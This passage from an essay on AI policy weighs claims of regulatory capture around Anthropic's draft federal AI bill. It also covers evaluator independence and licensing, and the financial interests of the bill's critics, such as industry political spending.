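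But there are less cynical explanations. The administration had already used its powers against Anthropic, so the company had reason to fear that officials would misuse a broad power to block models. Hashim acknowledged that the draft also improved on the main House bill in some areas, including companies' security and the risks of automated AI research. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had turned existing proposals into legislative text for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

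Safety groups had made similar objections to the June House draft, so they were not singling out Anthropic. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its limits on state laws. The draft also shows that Raji's fear was plausible, because a deal on catastrophic risk could weaken protections against present harms. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on labelling AI content.

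Export controls fit Stigler's prediction better than any of these bills. Anthropic supports American limits on sales of advanced chips to China, and these limits make it harder for Chinese labs to compete. Amodei counts this among the positions that have cost Anthropic money, and the controls have an obvious national security purpose, but they burden foreign rivals far more than they burden Anthropic.

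### Do evaluators tilt their findings?

Bass's theory also requires METR to be lenient with Anthropic. METR's published reviews give little support for that, since METR called one of Anthropic's central safety arguments far from adequate a few weeks before the company's listing. The following month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted an outside finding about the company's speed with Amodei's calls to slow down.

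Any law that requires outside testing also creates work for evaluators, whichever lab does well. Bass mentions this interest only briefly. Stigler applied his theory to professions as well as industries, and argued that practitioners use licensing to keep out competitors. Licensing AI evaluators could similarly protect METR and Apollo Research from cheaper newcomers.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators. Many safety advocates prefer it to Anthropic's draft. They may well be right, because a market without standards could reward lenient evaluators. But lawmakers should not let established evaluators write the licensing rules. Anthropic and the evaluators probably have opposite interests here, since a lab would gain from a wide choice of cheap auditors.

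### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks, a venture capitalist, said he was defending start-ups. In November 2025 the New York Times counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his or his firm's investments, and a spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. He was helping to set federal AI policy at the time and could help draft an executive order, so his conflict was more direct than that of a donor who pays for a test. Moskovitz, for example, can't order METR to change a finding.

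OpenAI had an interest too, because the groups it subpoenaed were challenging its restructuring or supporting laws that would apply to it. If a rival had secretly paid the groups, OpenAI could have used that to discredit their objections without answering them.

The AI industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many AI regulations, says it is fighting a "vast force" that wants to slow AI down. It had raised more than $100 million from technology investors and AI firms by late 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. That is more than six times what RAND received from Open Philanthropy in April and May 2023, and the committee could spend it on election campaigns, which charities like RAND may not do.

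Anthropic has joined this contest on the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. That is a much more direct attempt to influence lawmakers than a grant to METR, and the money came from Anthropic itself rather than from a foundation's endowment.
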